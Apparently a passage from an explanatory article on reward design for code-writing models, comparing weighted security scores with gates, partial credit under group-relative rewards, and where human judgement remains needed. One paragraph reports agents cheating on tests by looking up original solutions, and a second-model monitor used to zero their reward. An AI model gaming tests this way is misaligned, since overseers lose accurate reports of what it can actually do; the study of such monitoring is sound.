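The weighted sum selects the unsafe program and the gate selects the safe one (own calculation). Program A's lead in approval adds $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ to its score, so a security weight above 0.15 would put B ahead in this case. For a failed security check to outweigh any possible lead in approval, security needs a larger weight than approval, and the sum then works much like a gate on security.

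A false alarm lowers a program's reward by only 0.1 under this weighted sum, but the gate removes the entire reward. If the security check were Bandit, which flags ordinary random numbers, the gate would teach a model never to use them, even in a harmless simulation. A gate is therefore better suited to reliable checks, with a smaller penalty for doubtful ones. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) takes roughly this approach, lowering the reward when code passes its tests but triggers serious Bandit findings.

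A strict gate can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Jing and colleagues sampled eight programs for each task and rewarded each one relative to the others, so the model learns nothing from a task when all eight get the same score. With a gate, this happens whenever all eight fail, which would be about 39% of the time if every task had the starting model's 11% chance of success (own calculation). The real figure would be higher because the successes are concentrated in the easier tasks. To avoid this, they gave failed programs partial credit, but always less than any correct program gets.

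Some developers add checks to stop models from cheating on tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to inspect code that has passed its tests. The code gets zero reward if the second model concludes that the first one cheated. The Qwen Team reports that its agents sometimes looked up the original solution instead of working out their own. After the team started filtering out badly designed tasks and monitoring the agents' behaviour, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

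A gate protects only against what its checks can detect. Once two programs have passed, approval alone decides between them.

### What still needs human judgement

People still have to decide what the code should do. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. The team built an automated judge to find such mismatches between tests and instructions. Even with the best overall settings, about a quarter of its positive verdicts disagreed with human labels.

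Assessing maintainability also requires human judgement. A tool can easily check for type annotations and short functions, but only someone who knows the project can judge whether a change belongs in that part of the program or will get in the way of later work. METR's maintainers rejected patches for such reasons even when the tests passed. Experts disagree about commenting and how to divide code into functions, so a team can choose its own conventions and give them to raters as the standard.

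Checking security takes people as well as tools when the danger depends on how the program is used. An analyser can detect that a function runs any command it receives, but whether that is acceptable depends on who can call it. Speed needs the least human judgement because a profiler can measure it directly, though someone still has to decide how much readability to give up for a faster program.
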